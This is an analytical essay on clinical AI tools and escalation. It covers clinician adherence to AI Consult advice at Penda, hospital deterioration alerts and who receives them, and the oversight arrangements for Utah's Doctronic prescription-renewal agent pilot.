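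The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts.

| Question | Panel's answers |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly 91.8%, neutral 4.0%, no 4.2% |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
| Was the clinician's decision justified? | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

The panel found 716 decisions unjustified, but clinicians ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 289 of the unjustified decisions must have come from clinicians who followed the advice in part. For instance, a clinician might stop an unnecessary antibiotic but not order the test the alert also recommended.

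Accurate advice was not enough to make clinicians follow it. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement for the trial, so these figures are a better guide to ordinary use than the rates Penda achieved with coaching. But the two studies measured adherence differently, so comparing them can't show how much the lack of a campaign mattered.

### Why clinicians did not follow sound advice

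Advice can be safe and appropriate but not worth the time it takes. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026) that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. One helpful yellow alert, which she was free to ignore, advised her to check the heart of a four-month-old with a fever and a fast pulse. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. But if half the alerts add little, clinicians may reasonably skim them, and some in the 2025 study did complain of alert fatigue.

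Late advice was probably a major problem in the first month of the 2025 study, when replies were slow and some clinicians wrote their notes after the visit. It is a weaker explanation for the trial, which started after Penda fixed the delays, unless many clinicians had gone back to writing their notes late.

Workload better fits what happened in the trial. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with alerts and 13.0 without, and the extra time was concentrated in visits with many checks. At that pace, a clinician seeing patients one after another would see nearly one fewer patient an hour. In the trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians may have followed the quick parts of the advice and skipped the rest, which would explain why partial adherence was so common. The researchers did not test this.

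Sometimes clinicians could not do what the tool advised, or had good reason not to. Users of the first version told Obong'o and colleagues that it recommended medicines not available in Kenya and tests that their clinics rarely did. Penda later added local guidance to the instructions, but problems remained. One clinician in the 2025 study kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The trial's panel knew Kenyan practice and would probably have spotted a medicine that was unavailable there. They would have found it harder to tell from the notes that a clinic had run out of a medicine or that a patient could not afford a test. Some of the 716 decisions may therefore have been more reasonable than they looked.

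Habit is another plausible cause, particularly with antibiotics. In the trial, 76% of feverish patients in the AI Consult group received them, compared with 79% in the other group, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that prescribing them for fever is deeply ingrained. Patients may reinforce the habit. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. A clinician who follows an alert and withdraws an antibiotic may therefore improve the patient's care but leave the patient less satisfied.

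The outcome measure was a poor match for the tool's likely effect, which also helps explain why patients in the trial did no better. Trial co-author Alastair Denniston says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. Physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in more than half of visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so most errors probably had no effect that a phone call two weeks later would detect. If failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, a 13% reduction would lower the rate from 2.0% to about 1.7%, whereas the trial was large enough to detect a fall to 1%. Bilal Mateen, another co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

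Low adherence would make a benefit even harder to find. Suppose every patient heading for treatment failure had a red alert, and that following an alert in full prevented half of these failures while following it in part did nothing. If clinicians followed a fifth of the alerts in full, the failure rate would fall only from 2.0% to 1.8%. The trial therefore can't distinguish advice that doesn't help patients from advice that would help if clinicians followed it.

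## Who receives the escalation and whether they can act

Whether an alert helps depends at least as much on who receives it as on how well the score behind it ranks patients. At Penda, each alert went to the clinician whose plan it flagged, often while the patient was still in the room. A hospital can instead send its alerts to someone else, such as a rapid response team, which goes to the bedside of ward patients who are getting worse.

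Two hospital studies suggest how much it matters who receives an alert. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes an earlier project by Bedoya and others that automated NEWS, a score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Frontline nurses largely ignored it, and neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care changed. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used the Epic Deterioration Index, which had ranked patients by risk slightly less accurately than NEWS in the comparison at Yale. But the group sent the alerts to rapid response teams, and deaths fell.

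### Straight to the rapid response team

The software at RWJBarnabas recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record. Scores below 30 are green, 30 to 59 are yellow, and 60 or more are red. If a score is red, the software texts the rapid response team with the main reason for the alert. According to Becker's Hospital Review, RWJBarnabas chose to alert this team instead of the attending doctor or bedside nurse to limit the administrative burden and avoid delays.

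An attending doctor may be in an operating theatre or on another ward when a message arrives, and a bedside nurse who receives one usually has to call somebody else before treatment can change. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* argues more generally for alerting the rapid response team directly. Hospitals with these teams still fail to rescue some patients, mostly because ward staff don't notice the deterioration or don't call the team. An automatic message gives the patient a second chance if the nurse is busy or misjudges the signs, and the nurse can still call the team as well.

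Thomas Nahass, an intensive care physician at RWJBarnabas, and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals and published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that 23.1% of these patients died in hospital before the hospitals introduced the system and 18.6% afterwards. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjusting for differences in the patients' risk (an odds ratio of 0.82). The adjusted result is equivalent to a fall in the death rate from 23.1% to about 20%.

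The flagship hospital began a pilot in May 2023, three more hospitals tested the system later that year, and the whole group was using it by March 2024. This staggered start makes a before-and-after comparison more convincing, because a mild flu season or a new national guideline would also affect the hospitals still waiting for the alerts. But most of the hospitals started within a few months of each other, which left little time to compare those with the alerts to those without. The group was also finishing its move to Epic's records during this period, which could have changed care in other ways.

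Patients whose scores peaked just below 60 are a useful comparison group because they were in the same hospitals at the same time but did not trigger a message to the team. If their death rate fell as much as that of patients above 60, the messages were probably not the reason. Rutgers Health gives no figures for them. A fall in their death rate would also be hard to interpret, because RWJBarnabas trained its staff at the same time, and a nurse who has learned to watch for deterioration may give better care to a patient with a score of 58.

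The number of team visits also suggests that the messages were only part of the cause. Rapid response teams were activated in 25.3% of high-risk stays before the change and 37.5% after it, or about 12 more activations per 100 patients. The adjusted result implies about three fewer deaths per 100. If the additional activations produced the whole benefit, more than one in four of them saved a life, which is hard to believe. The teams may also have arrived several hours sooner for patients they would have seen anyway. The researchers credit a combination of training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams.

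The high-risk group's lower death rate could also result from more frequent measurement. If trained staff measure vital signs more often, the software has more chances to record an abnormal value, and some patients who are not very ill will reach 60. Adding them to the high-risk group lowers its death rate without saving anyone. Risk adjustment should correct for some of this, but perhaps not all.

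More than 60% of high-risk stays still had no team activation. For some of those patients, the rules described below withheld the message. In other cases, the team presumably looked at the record and decided not to come. So the people who would have to make the visit screen even direct messages.

### Nurses who read the record first

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, has remote nurses screen alerts before hospital staff are contacted. Its Advance Alert Monitor software estimates every hour how likely a ward patient is to deteriorate within 12 hours, meaning to die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. It produces an alert when the risk reaches 8%. Ward staff do not see the score or the alert. A specially trained remote nurse reads the patient's record and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls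 the patient's physician. The physician can then start a rescue protocol, arrange an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse follows the case to make sure these steps happen.

The rapid response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients of their own, so an alert does not take them away from someone else's bedside. The software produces only about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or ten a day in a hospital with 350 ward patients. Keeping the volume this low limits sensitivity to 49%, so the hospitals still need ward staff to notice the other half of deteriorating patients.

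After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the system at the other 19, one after another, between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the alert threshold where the system was running with patients who reached it where the system was not. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), and about one death was avoided for every 26 patients who reached the threshold.

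This comparison counts every patient who reached the threshold, including any whose alert the remote nurse decided not to pass on. If the nurses wrongly dismissed some alerts, the 15.8% includes any resulting deaths. A study that followed only the patients the team visited would have missed those deaths.

Escobar and colleagues also checked whether the system drew attention away from ward patients without an alert. These patients showed no sign of higher mortality (relative risk of death 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02), but they went home very slightly later.

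The study's weak point is that it is unclear what the alerts changed. The researchers found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign measurements, treatments or decisions about resuscitation, and they could not rule out that a broad change in hospital culture lowered the death rate. The rollout was also only partly randomized. The three hospitals with the most expected deaths started first, in random order, but the order of the others was not random.

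Kaiser and RWJBarnabas had similar results, although one sends alerts straight to the team and the other has a nurse read the record first. RWJBarnabas's odds ratio of 0.82 corresponds, at its death rates, to a relative risk of about 0.86, close to Kaiser's 0.84. This suggests that having a team that is free to come matters more than how the team is alerted. It doesn't prove that screening by a nurse makes no difference, because the studies differ in their patients, scores and length of follow-up.

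### Alerts to the patient's own nurse and doctor

Stanford Hospital used the same Epic score as RWJBarnabas but sent its alerts to the patient's nurse and physician. When the score reached 65, both received a message telling them to meet for a short, structured discussion with a checklist of possible reasons for deterioration. They were supposed to consider preventive steps, but the hospital did not require any particular one. It had set up the score to warn them 6 to 18 hours ahead so that they would have time to take such steps.

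*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the system on four general medical units using regression discontinuity. Patients whose scores peak at 64.9 and 65.1 are almost equally ill, but only the second sets off an alert. Small accidents of measurement place such patients on one side of the threshold or the other, essentially at random. The method fits one line to the outcomes of patients below 65 and another to the outcomes of those above it. If the rate of bad outcomes is heading for 40% as scores approach 65 from below, but starts at 30% just above it, the alert has reduced bad outcomes by 10 percentage points for patients at the threshold.

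The actual gap was 10.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). This estimate uses only the patients whose scores peaked within seven points of 65, about 960 of the 9,938. Wards without the alerts had no significant gap at 65, as we would expect if the alerts caused the gap. But the result is fragile, because the confidence interval began to include zero when the analysis included patients more than nine points from the threshold. The method also can't measure how the alerts affect a patient with a score of 85, who may be so obviously ill that nobody needs an alert.

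Gallo and colleagues counted transfers to intensive care, cardiac or respiratory arrests, and calls to the rapid response team as bad outcomes. By that measure, the increase in team calls at RWJBarnabas would count as harm. Stanford wanted the ward's own staff to act early enough that nobody would need the team, while RWJBarnabas wanted the team to come sooner. Suppose a patient is slowly becoming breathless because of fluid in the lungs. At Stanford, the nurse and doctor talk, the doctor prescribes a diuretic, and the case counts as a success. If a critical care nurse comes at RWJBarnabas and the patient gets the same diuretic, the visit would count as a bad outcome by Stanford's measure.

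Calls to the team are therefore a poor way to compare the two hospitals. They could also fall at Stanford for a bad reason, if staff who had just discussed a patient felt less need to ask for help. Deaths are a fairer measure. At Stanford's threshold, the alerts reduced deaths by an estimated 0.4 points, but the confidence interval runs from 6.4 points fewer to 5.6 points more. That range easily includes the benefit reported at RWJBarnabas, so we can't tell from this study whether alerting a patient's own nurse and doctor saves fewer lives than alerting a team.

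### A randomised trial that found little

The study with the strongest design, *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), had the least encouraging result. Kollef, Chen and colleagues sent alerts about some patients straight to the rapid response team and hid the alerts about others on eight medical units at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. Among the 571 patients studied, 17.8% of those with visible alerts moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those with hidden alerts. Deaths did not fall either, although patients with visible alerts spent slightly less time in hospital.

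The trial was too small to contradict the later studies. With fewer than 300 patients in each group, chance alone could shift the difference in transfers by about six percentage points either way, which is more than the benefits at Kaiser and RWJBarnabas. But the trial suggests that alerting the right people may not be enough, because a team can still arrive, find nothing it can treat, and leave.

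Two smaller before-and-after studies favour automatic messages. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, connected a vital-signs monitor to the rapid response team on two ward areas of a British hospital. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. More of the notifications also led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways, so this study at least shows what the staff did differently.

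Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, studied a hospital in Riyadh where ward nurses had been taking vital signs, calculating a warning score by hand and calling the rapid response team themselves. After a wireless network took over the scoring and the calling, resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 patient days. Neither study had a comparison group from the same period, so other improvements in care at the hospital could have produced the same results.

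No study has randomly assigned the same alerts to different recipients and compared the outcomes. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients in New York. Alerts about one group went either to the patients' nurses and physicians or to a rapid response team, and alerts about the other group went to nobody, so the study compared alerts with no alerts. The evidence for choosing the recipient carefully therefore comes from comparisons between hospitals that differed in many other ways.

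### Alerts with nobody assigned to respond

Clinicians can overlook acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, because the first sign is often a small rise in a blood test result. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether alerting clinicians would help. The trial included 6,030 patients at six Yale-affiliated hospitals. For a randomly chosen half, the record alerted the clinicians already treating the patient, and no additional team came to help.

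The alerts correctly identified patients with kidney injury but did not improve their outcomes. According to the NHS's summary of the trial, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury within 14 days (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians ordered a few more urine and blood tests and recorded the diagnosis more often, but neither of these treats kidney injury.

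At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without, according to Physician's Weekly. If the alerts caused the whole difference, they led to about one extra death for every 14 patients with alerts.

Differences within a small part of a trial are often due to chance, and the alerts did not raise the death rate across all six hospitals combined. But *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a review that pooled this trial with others, reports that the trial's researchers believed the harm at the non-teaching hospitals was real. They suggested unnecessary intravenous fluid as one explanation. Dialysis and worsening kidney injury were about as common at the non-teaching hospitals as elsewhere, which fits the fluid explanation because too much fluid can kill through the heart and lungs without making the kidneys worse,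 but fits chance equally well. Teaching hospitals may also have more junior doctors and specialists to question a hasty treatment, though the trial did not test this.

An alert that only flags a problem leaves the choice of treatment to whoever is on duty. The same research group later tried a narrower alert, which appeared when a patient with kidney injury was taking a drug that could make it worse. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) describes a randomised trial of this alert with more than 5,000 patients. Clinicians stopped significantly more of these drugs, and one subgroup of patients did better. Clinicians can stop a drug in seconds without help, so responding to this alert required much less capacity.

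*Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports on a hospital that paired its kidney alert with a standard set of treatment steps. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 36.7% to 30.5%. This was a before-and-after study, so it is much weaker evidence than either trial. In the pooled review, kidney alerts in general were unlikely to reduce the risk of death by as much as 10% and were linked to more dialysis.

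The trials of home monitoring for heart failure described earlier follow a similar pattern. Tele-HF produced about 19 alerts a day for every 100 patients, which one nurse could probably answer. But a nurse who learns that a patient has gained two kilograms may not be allowed to change the dose of a diuretic. The physicians in TIM-HF2 had both the time and the authority to change it.

A good response can't make up for a poor signal, though. If daily weights and symptoms give poor warning, as the BEAT-HF paper suggests they may, a telemedical centre staffed by physicians would have phoned the wrong patients, or phoned the right ones too late.

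### Direct, screened and tiered routes

A hospital with staff to respond to alerts must also decide how the alerts reach them. With direct routing, every alert goes to the person who will act. With screened routing, someone reads the record first and passes on only some of the alerts. With tiered routing, the most serious alerts go directly to the person who will act, and the rest go to a screener or a list.

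In an invented example, a hospital gets 100 alerts a week, of which 20 are warranted. A visit by the response team takes 30 minutes, and reading a record takes 10. The screener forwards 95% of the warranted alerts and 25% of the needless ones. Under tiered routing, the 30 most serious alerts, 12 of them warranted, skip the screener.

| Per week | Direct | Screened | Tiered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by the team | 100 | 39 | 53 |
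| Team's time | 50 hours | 19.5 hours | 26.5 hours |
| Screener's time | None | 16.7 hours | 11.7 hours |
| Warranted alerts lost at the screen | None | 1 | 0.4 |
| Alerts delayed by at least 10 minutes | None | 100 | 70 |

Screening saves the team 30 hours but takes about 17 hours of the screener's time. It also misses one patient a week who needed a visit, or about 50 a year. Some of them will set off another alert or get help from a ward nurse who notices the problem. Tiered routing misses fewer than half as many and spares the sickest patients the delay, but takes seven more hours of the team's time. Its advantage depends on the software putting the right patients in the top tier. If the 30 alerts that skip the screener are no more likely to be warranted than the rest, tiered routing is no better than exempting 30 alerts at random.

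The delay matters more for some conditions than for others. Kaiser's software predicts 12 hours ahead, and its designers did not intend the alerts to need an immediate response, so ten minutes of reading does the patient very little harm. A blocked artery in the brain is more urgent, so it makes sense that Medanta's software alerts three specialists at once without waiting for anyone to check the scan. The delay is also only ten minutes if the screener is free. Otherwise, alerts wait for the screener and may then wait again for the team.

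Screening is cheaper for a large organisation. Kaiser's remote nurses cover 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals could not do this. A single small hospital would have to pay someone to work overnight for perhaps one alert. Software could do part of the screening without a night salary. COMPOSER-LLM, for example, searches the notes of patients with intermediate sepsis scores. But a hospital would need to know how many warranted alerts the software discards, which it can learn only by having clinicians review a sample of the discarded alerts.

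A remote nurse who screens alerts from the record can also miss signs that nobody has charted, such as a patient turning grey and no longer talking to her daughter. A bedside nurse would know this, but neither the Kaiser nor the RWJBarnabas route includes one in its first steps. The hospitals partly reduce this problem by sending someone to see the patient before treatment changes.

### When the software should keep quiet

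Hospitals also reduce the team's workload with suppression rules, which block alerts even when the score is above the threshold. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software at RWJBarnabas sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours.

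Excluding intensive care patients is easy to justify because they already have the attention an alert would bring. Patients receiving comfort care have chosen relief of symptoms over attempts to prolong life, so a rescue team would be unwelcome. A hospital has to apply the comfort care exclusion precisely. Kaiser does not calculate scores for patients receiving only comfort care, but it does for patients who have declined resuscitation, since someone who does not want chest compressions may still want antibiotics.

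Pausing alerts about a patient after a recent one carries more risk, because a patient who is stable when the team leaves can be dying three hours later. At Duke, according to DIHI, the university's institute for health innovation, software checks each patient every 20 minutes, and after it pages someone about a patient it sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. Without the pause, it could send 18 pages in that time about a patient who stayed above the threshold. The pause also gives staff time to collect new data.

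RWJBarnabas's rule about sepsis alerts can also block a message to the response team just when that message is most valuable, because the ward has missed something. If a busy nurse dismisses a sepsis alert and the patient's score then climbs past 60, the earlier alert stops the system from messaging the response team. A hospital could avoid this by starting the pause only after someone has examined the patient, or by ending it early if the score rises sharply. RWJBarnabas and Rutgers are now working on alerts for patients whose scores are rising fast, which might catch some of these cases.

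### Earlier warning without earlier care

Outside hospital, warnings often go to the patient. Price and Von Raesfeld (2026) argue in *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors* that monitors and AI systems now find problems in minutes, while a clinical response can take weeks. In their view, earlier detection without earlier care "simply redistributes anxiety". Patients who learn of an abnormal finding watch their symptoms more closely, search for information and try to interpret the data themselves while they wait for a professional.

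Suppose a wearable monitor flags a possible heart problem on 1 March, and the first available appointment with a cardiologist is on 29 March. If the patient would have noticed symptoms and been seen at the end of the month anyway, the monitor has added four weeks of worry without bringing treatment any closer. The warning helps only if it gets the patient an earlier appointment or comes with information they can act on, such as which symptoms mean they should go to an emergency department. Giving one patient an earlier appointment also delays others, unless the clinic has spare appointments.

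The article is an editorial that was not peer reviewed, and one of its two authors edits the journal that published it. It relies on a single patient's story and general evidence about staff shortages, so it can't show how common this harm is or how it compares with the benefit to patients saved by an early warning. Some people would also rather know and wait than not know. But studies of detection leave out this harm, because they count a patient who is correctly flagged on 1 March as a success whatever happens afterwards.

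A hospital or clinic can check its capacity to respond before it switches an alert on. During validation, RWJBarnabas checked how often alerts would fire and whether they concerned the right patients, and it adjusted the system, which was too sensitive. The next step is to compare the expected number of alerts with responders' available hours, including nights and weekends. If nobody can respond after 10 p.m., the hospital can pay for a night team, share remote staff with other hospitals, or accept that the alert will work only in the daytime and tell the ward. Price and Von Raesfeld also propose that patients and clinicians decide together where to set the threshold and how soon a warned patient can expect an answer.

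## Agents that act unless they escalate

When an agent acts unless it escalates, a missed escalation can mean that a patient gets treatment no clinician has reviewed. For example, a woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, asks for another 90 days' supply. She has had black stools for a week, which can be a sign of bleeding in the gut. If the agent that handles renewals doesn't escalate her request, she gets three more months of a drug that may be making her bleed.

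In an alert system, the threshold determines how often staff hear about possible problems, but in an agent that acts by default, it determines which cases the agent may handle on its own. A company that makes such an agent slightly less cautious is therefore letting it treat patients whom a physician used to assess. LaRocco and colleagues argue that because no clinician takes part in the initial decision, only the agent's estimate of its own confidence determines whether one ever sees the case. That is a little too strong if patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician, but they are unlikely to ask if they don't know that anything is wrong.

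Missed and needless escalations both do more harm when an agent acts by default than they do in an alert system. If the agent fails to escalate, the treatment itself can harm the patient. If it escalates needlessly, the patient can be left without tablets while waiting for a physician. Neither continuing nor stopping apixaban is a safe default, because continuing it may worsen a bleed and stopping it may let a clot form.

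### Four ways to involve a clinician

The most cautious arrangement requires a clinician to approve every action before it takes effect. The clinician reviews a long series of proposals, most of them sound, and approval can become routine. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for leaders of academic medical centres, argues that a clinician who has approved 200 recommendations without incident will review the next one less carefully than the first. It warns that an override rate near zero may mean the reviewer has stopped checking. Such a low rate may also mean that the agent is very good, and a hospital could find out which by planting a few wrong proposals among the real ones.

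If an agent needs approval, a proposal that the clinician is too busy to read leaves the patient waiting, but if the clinician only has a veto, the agent goes ahead with the treatment. daGOAT, the only published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing that LaRocco and colleagues know of, used a veto. An algorithm analysed laboratory results and prescribed an immune-suppressing drug for graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted cells attack the patient's body, and a physician could overrule it. A low number of vetoes would be as ambiguous as a low override rate.

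A hospital can also require approval only for riskier classes of action. The guide would have a clinician approve every medical order and medication list change, but it makes approval optional for messages an agent sends to a clinical queue. This reserves clinicians' attention for the actions that could do the most harm. It fails when a dangerous case falls into a lower-risk class, such as when a patient mentions chest pain while renewing an allergy prescription.

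With review after the fact, the agent acts and a clinician reads the case later. The patient doesn't have to wait, and the clinician can read the case at a quiet time, but by then any error has already reached the patient. According to the guide, this arrangement is acceptable only if the actions are easy to reverse, there are too many to approve one by one, and the system reliably flags unusual ones before they cause harm.

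Auditing a sample of the agent's cases takes the least attention from clinicians. The audit lets them estimate how often the agent is wrong, which can lead to improvements, but it does nothing for patients outside the sample.

The table compares the four using invented numbers. An agent issues 1,000 renewals a month, ten of them unsafe, and a clinician needs three minutes to read each case. Six of the ten unsafe renewals are in the riskiest fifth.

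| Arrangement | Reading time per month | Unsafe renewals read before the drug goes out | Unsafe renewals read at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every renewal | 50 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Approve the riskiest fifth | 10 hours | 6 | 6 |
| Review every renewal afterwards | 50 hours | 0 | 10 |
| Audit a random 5% | 2.5 hours | 0 | 0.5 |

Reviewing everything afterwards takes as much attention as approving everything beforehand, so its only advantages are that it is faster for the patient and more convenient for the clinician. The 5% audit would include at least one of the ten unsafe renewals in only about 40% of months. These figures count the cases a clinician reads, and a clinician who approves out of habit will catch fewer of the unsafe renewals.

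### What Utah lets Doctronic's agent do

Utah's pilot is designed to move from approving every renewal to reviewing renewals afterwards, and then to auditing a sample. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes medicines and blood thinners. The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

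The patient first proves her identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose, then checks Surescripts, a network with records of prescriptions, for a more recent one. The agent then asks why she takes the drug, how well it is working and whether she has had the appropriate laboratory tests. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the agent approves the renewal.

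A case goes to a physician if there is a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information, or signs of a complication from the drug, or if the case falls outside guidelines or exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement does not specify. Patients can request a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of the company's physicians.

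If the software can't verify the patient or the prescription, it does not escalate. It tells the patient it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. This is a sensible precaution against fraud, but a patient with a torn label could run out of tablets without any clinician knowing.

In the last stage, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter. The quarterly analysis can reveal needless escalations, but only the monthly sample can find cases the agent should have escalated but didn't.

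The state has since tightened the first stage, which originally covered 250 patients in total. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it moves to the second phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, since 250 safe renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence that the agent can safely renew blood thinners. The agent had completed fewer than 600 requests by September, so at most two groups could have reached 250 by then. Even 250 prescriptions is a small sample for detecting rare harm. If none of the 250 involved a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level.

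The low volume also weakens the case for ending physician approval of each request. Through September, patients made an average of eight or nine requests a day. At six minutes each, one physician could review a day's requests in under an hour, so the pilot does not yet meet the guide's condition that there be too many cases to approve individually.

### The first five months

For every 100 requests, the published results of the physicians' reviews work out as follows.

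| Agent's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew: 72 | About 65.5 | About 6.5, wanted more information |
| Escalate: 28 | About 19.3 | About 8.7, considered it too cautious |

By this count, physicians thought about 26 requests in 100 needed more than a simple renewal, and the agent escalated 19 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. The percentages come from TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the recommended renewals for which the first had wanted more information. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, which would raise the sensitivity to 90%. But a second opinion on disagreements alone can only improve the agent's score, and no second physician appears to have reviewed the renewals that the first approved.

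The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. If so, some disagreements with the agent reflect differences between physicians rather than its mistakes.

A physician who wants more information hasn't necessarily prevented harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely.

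Doctronic must report every month how many requests the agent accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed with the agent. It must also submit redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases and report complaints and any harm it learns about. The harm reports can miss cases, because a patient hospitalized with a bleed may never tell Doctronic.

The agreement lists how often physicians agree with the agent as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. A later pilot, in which Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric medicines, is stricter. Physicians must agree with the agent on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a briefing from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short. A minimum rate also carries a risk, because reviewers who approve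 everything without reading it would help the agent pass. This is another reason the state needs independent reviewers.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests in response to the overcautious escalations. Unless the agent improves, that would reduce delays but increase missed cases. The state says it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution, and it says in its FAQ that companies gain nothing by escalating less. The claim about companies seems doubtful, because Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and presumably has to pay for the physicians' time that each escalation uses.

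### Access to medicines and contact with clinicians

Supporters argue that the usual way of renewing a prescription already harms patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. New patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the agent could renew an eligible prescription in minutes.

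The figure of 125,000 greatly overstates what a renewal agent could prevent. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. That share includes patients who can't afford the drug, and an agent does not make it cheaper. After three months, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

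Doctronic also argues that renewals take up physicians' time and contribute to burnout. The agent saves physicians no time while they review every case, so this benefit depends on reducing the review. A simpler remedy is to write prescriptions that last a year, which can save physicians two hours a day, according to an American Medical Association article cited in the company's proposal. But that wouldn't help patients who have no physician.

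The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board learned of the pilot only after its launch, and in April asked the state to suspend it immediately. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or rash at a renewal visit, a clinician can work out whether the drug is responsible.

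In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every refill. That addresses the concern about immediate safety, but not the concern about later phases, when most patients would get renewals without any review. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

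Whether patients lose contact with clinicians depends on what the agent replaces. The state's memorandum notes that in ordinary practice, a covering clinician often approves refills from a queue with little individual review. An agent that asks every patient about side effects might detect more of them than this review does. If the agent replaces an appointment, however, the patient loses the physical examination and the clinician's chance to notice something the patient didn't think to report. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew a drug without seeing a clinician, so some contact remains.

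### Rules that do not depend on the agent's judgement

The memorandum also acknowledges that the agent lacks important information. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full health record might show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop the drug. Such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

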